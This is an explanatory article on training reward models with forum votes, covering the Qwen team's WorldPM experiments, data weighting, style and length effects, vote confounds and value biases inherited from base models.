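The Qwen team first compared the forums by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on 800,000 pairs from each site and testing the resulting models without any fine-tuning. Each pair consists of two random answers to the same question with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). On Stack Exchange, an answer accepted by the asker gets one extra upvote.

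The tests include RMB, whose labels come mostly from GPT-4, and both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One half of PPE uses real users' choices, and the other uses answers that a program can check. The last column shows ArmoRM, an existing open reward model.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 83.3% | 77.0% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
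| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 75.0% | 60.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| RMB | 76.7% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 66.1% | 72.3% |
| PPE, users' choices | 62.8% | 62.9% | 55.1% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 64.3% |

Stack Exchange votes beat votes from the other two forums on every test, and Reddit votes were barely better than chance at predicting users' choices between chatbots. Votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone did about as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange. The Qwen team conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. That may be true simply because people who ask about integrals and people who ask a chatbot for travel tips both want a clear answer to their question.

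Training on pairs with a wider vote margin, which might seem a clearer sign of preference, raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on another. Models trained only on pairs one or two votes apart scored 79.9% on RewardBench, against 85.2% for models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart. On RM-Bench, the models trained on close pairs did better, with 75.2% against 71.1%. The Qwen team say the vote margin makes no significant difference, although the scores differed by four or five points on each benchmark.

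To clean the data, they also dropped every pair on which a 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the voters. This raised Quora's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but Stack Exchange's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They then trained on the rejected pairs alone. The model trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement scored 15.8%, far below chance.

The experiment can't show whether the rejected votes are genuine preferences or noise, though the Qwen team argue from it that they are genuine and that developers should keep them. If voters had chosen at random on some pairs, half of those votes would disagree with the reward model by chance. A network trained only on the disagreeing votes would learn the reverse of the reward model's judgments and score far below 50%, as it would if the votes were sincere dissent.

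Developers can also give doubtful pairs less weight instead of discarding them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) multiply each comparison's Bradley-Terry loss by its own weight. They train a reward model, calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on a trusted set of comparisons, adjust the weights to lower that loss, and repeat.

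The test used 155,577 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. Weights guided by 6,796 trusted comparisons in science, mathematics and coding cut the loss on new questions in those fields by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted model's loss must therefore have been about 0.68, barely below the 0.693 that a model gets by predicting 50% every time. The best method that selected examples and discarded the rest reached 0.619. Part of the gain from weighting probably comes from favoring relevant examples, not just clean ones. The method should also work on forum votes, but a developer would need thousands of good comparisons to guide it.

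### Fifteen million pairs

For the main experiment in *WorldPM*, the Qwen team collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, nearly three times as many as Askell and colleagues had from that site. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the data, in batches of 10,000 pairs, and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets during training.

| Tests | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
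|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws: factual errors, off-topic or incomplete answers | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Checkable answers: code, mathematics, knowledge, exact instructions | No improvement | Falls weakly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all |
| Opinions: Arena users, HelpSteer2 annotators, GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

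On the tests with planted flaws, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data lowered it by roughly the same percentage. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy can exploit a reward model that overlooks such flaws.

The largest model's training loss suddenly dropped at about 12.6 million pairs, while its gradients spiked. The Qwen team call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest, based on one training curve, that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

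The flat results on opinions have several possible causes. One is that the loss penalizes overconfidence, so it can rise even when the model's choices stay the same. Suppose a model picks the right response in 65% of pairs and all its score gaps are 0.62, the log-odds of 65%. Its average loss is 0.647. If more training doubles every gap, the model makes the same choices, but its loss rises to 0.688. In a later analysis, however, the Qwen team rescaled the scores to suit each test, and more votes still brought no improvement, so overconfidence is at most part of the explanation.

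Some of the test labels are also wrong. In one example, a user asked whether *a* + *c* always divides *b* + *d* when *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*. It doesn't. For example, 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user preferred an answer with a false proof over one with this counterexample. The vote-trained model scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which gives the correct answer a 93% probability of being preferred, but the test counts this as a mistake.

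The Qwen team's main suspect is style. To measure its effect, they fitted

P(first response preferred) = σ(α × score gap + β · style gap)

where the style gap compares the two responses' length and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Fitting α and β to each test's own labels lets the formula supply any taste for long or decorated answers that the reward model lacks. The correction barely changed the results for HelpSteer2's trained annotators but changed them considerably for Arena users and GPT-4. With style taken into account, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on Arena users' choices, though not quite on GPT-4's.

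The models relied heavily on length at first and less as training went on. Very early in training, they were right on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second kept rising. The models' choices depended on length more than the voters' did, although longer answers do tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange.

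As a result, when the vote-trained models picked the best of 256 drafts, their picks became shorter as training continued. On Arena Hard, whose instructions tell the judge to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction, the largest model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

### What remains after fine-tuning

The Qwen team then fine-tuned models with and without the vote stage on three datasets. These are the average gains from the vote stage over their 18 reward-model tests, in percentage points and with style taken into account:

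| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | +2.6 | +3.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | +1.3 | +0.3 |

Gains were largest on questions with checkable answers. On PPE's mathematics test, for example, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 7.2 points with the smallest dataset, 5.4 with the middle one and 3.7 with the largest. With 800,000 pairs, the same model got worse on seven of the 18 tests, and its average gain was close to zero. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, so size may not be the only reason for the smaller gains. The paper's figures look larger because they are relative. Its "14.08%" improvement on RM-Bench's coding questions is a rise from 60.75% to 69.30%, or 8.6 points.

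Some gains are much bigger without the style correction. On OffsetBias, a test with well-written but wrong answers, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 rose from 63.8% to 82.4% without the correction and from 78.9% to 86.6% with it. More than half of the raw gain seems to come from the model rewarding style less. That part still matters in practice, because a policy trained on the raw scores gets no style correction.

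Fine-tuning can also make a model lose some of what it learned from the votes. The vote-trained model scored around 90% on OffsetBias and on RM-Bench's factual errors before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, the 72-billion-parameter version scored 88.1% on OffsetBias and 79.5% on the factual errors.

To test the effect on policies, the Qwen team fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on private preference data, one with the vote stage and one without, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with GRPO. On Alibaba's own tests, the vote stage raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 in coding, from 61.2 to 66.2 in following instructions, and from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing. The gains were smaller in mathematics (2.3 points) and open questions (1.1). Arena Hard rose from 91.1 to 93.1, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, barely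 changed. These results are encouraging, but they come from one pair of reward models, and Alibaba's tests follow Arena Hard's method, which uses a language model as the judge.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a paper by other researchers, uses the 72-billion-parameter version of this model, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, as a baseline and describes it as state of the art.

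Like the 2021 experiments, these comparisons don't isolate the value of the votes, because the models with the vote stage were also trained on about 30 billion more tokens of questions and answers than those without it. *GRAM* (2025) describes a stage that could serve as a control. Its reward model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, without a label for the better one, and only then learns from human preferences. If that kind of training on Stack Exchange answers gave similar gains, the gains would be due to the text, and developers could use forums that have no votes.

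### Ranked pairs under the name "binary"

The Qwen team describe training their model to score the answer with more votes above a different answer with fewer, which Askell and colleagues called ranked pretraining. This description contradicts the team's statement that they follow Askell and colleagues' "binary" method, which had transferred better than ranking. A binarized pair would contain the same answer twice, with different labels.

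The most likely explanation is that the Qwen team took "binary" to mean comparing two answers at a time instead of ranking a whole list. *WorldPM* shows that ranked pairs can work well at a much larger scale. It doesn't show whether binarized pairs would have worked better, so it doesn't confirm the advantage they had in 2021.

Ranked pairs have the practical benefit of teaching the model to score answers to the same question against each other, so the Qwen team could test it on ordinary benchmarks before fine-tuning. Scores from binarized training can't be compared as directly between answers.

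Askell and colleagues had to add a language-modeling loss to get good transfer, while the Qwen team describe training with only the Bradley-Terry loss. The Qwen team's larger models, larger batches or low learning rate may have made the extra loss unnecessary, but the two setups differ in too many ways to tell.

### What does a vote measure?

A comment's vote total depends on how many people saw it as well as how much they liked it. Suppose 1,000 people read an early comment and 4% upvote it, while 200 people read a late comment and 10% upvote it. The early comment wins by 40 votes to 20, although readers liked the late one more.

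The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a collection of Reddit comment pairs, deals with this by including a pair only if the comment with more votes was also posted later. This rule would exclude the pair above. If 30% of the late comment's readers had upvoted it, it would have won by 60 to 40 despite its smaller audience, and the pair would have been included.

The rule removes the advantage of being early but discards many sound pairs. Because the newer comment wins every remaining pair, a model could also learn to favor phrases that show a comment came late, such as "as others have said". The rule doesn't correct for the influence of jokes, length or confident tone. The Qwen team chose their pairs by net votes alone, so older answers probably have an unfair advantage in their data.

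*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used SHP-2, the successor to SHP, to examine what voters rewarded on the Reddit board r/askacademia. It scored each quality by counting how often the comment with more votes had more of that quality, subtracting how often it had less, and dividing by the number of pairs. The highest scores were 0.248 for answering the core question and 0.193 for adding helpful facts. If there were no ties, 0.248 would mean that the comment with more votes was ahead on that quality in 62% of pairs. The top quality in human comparisons of summaries scored 0.596, so the r/askacademia votes favor answering the question and adding helpful facts, but only weakly.

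Part of what voters like may be hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested this on 42 prediction tasks, including votes on Mathematics Stack Exchange, jokes on Reddit's r/Jokes and stories on r/WritingPrompts. For each task they built three predictors:

- One uses only programs, which might count paragraphs or check a formula.
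- One adds written criteria, such as "misdirection", which a language model applies to each text.
- One is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained directly on the texts and labels, much like a reward model trained on votes.

They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random popular text above a random unpopular one, where 0.5 is guessing. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is then

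(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

For story upvotes, 144 criteria and programs reached 0.665 and the trained model 0.79, so the share is 57%. For upvoted jokes it was about 85%, which surprised the researchers. Across the mathematics tasks, criteria missed between 8% and 26%. Programs that checked correctness on these tasks predicted which answer the asker would accept with an AUC of at most 0.55, compared with about 0.65 for written criteria such as a brief, clear argument. Most posted answers are presumably correct, so askers choose between them based on other qualities.

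Confounds could explain the missing part, since a trained model can also learn that horror prompts attract more votes. Spangher and colleagues looked for such variables, including the time of day, and removed or corrected for those they found. On the story task, correcting for 70 of them moved the trained model's AUC toward 0.73. If the criteria's AUC stayed at 0.665, their share would rise from 57% to 72%, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

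This supports training on votes, because a reward model can learn from them what a list of criteria leaves out. When the two predictors chose among answers to the same mathematics question, the trained model picked the accepted answer 6.7 percentage points more often. But its training data came from the same forum, and the study doesn't test whether these preferences transfer to chatbot responses. The gap also tended to be wider where more people contributed to a judgment, so votes may contain more of this unstated preference than the choices of a few labelers.

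### Values from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on, rather than from voters or labelers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends". The probabilities that the original language models gave these words showed the same difference, even before instruction training.

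To see whether training on human preferences would remove the bias, the researchers trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early in training but did not close. Roughly 100,000 or more comparisons largely closed it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Another pair of models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a loss that preserves the ability to write text, which may also have preserved the bias.

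None of these experiments included a vote stage, so we can only guess what they imply for one. Because fifteen million votes are far more than 100,000 comparisons, they might weaken the base model's values considerably. But a language-modeling loss like Askell and colleagues' could counteract this, since it is meant to keep the original network intact.

Training on the votes would also teach the model the voters' values. Stack Exchange users are not representative of the public, and if a few thousand human comparisons can't remove what a model learned from web pages, they may not remove what it learned from these users either. But fine-tuning reduced the vote-trained model's ability to spot factual errors, so it might also weaken the voters' values. A developer could test this by training Llama and Gemma models on the same votes and repeating the one-word questions before the vote stage,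 after it, and after fine-tuning.
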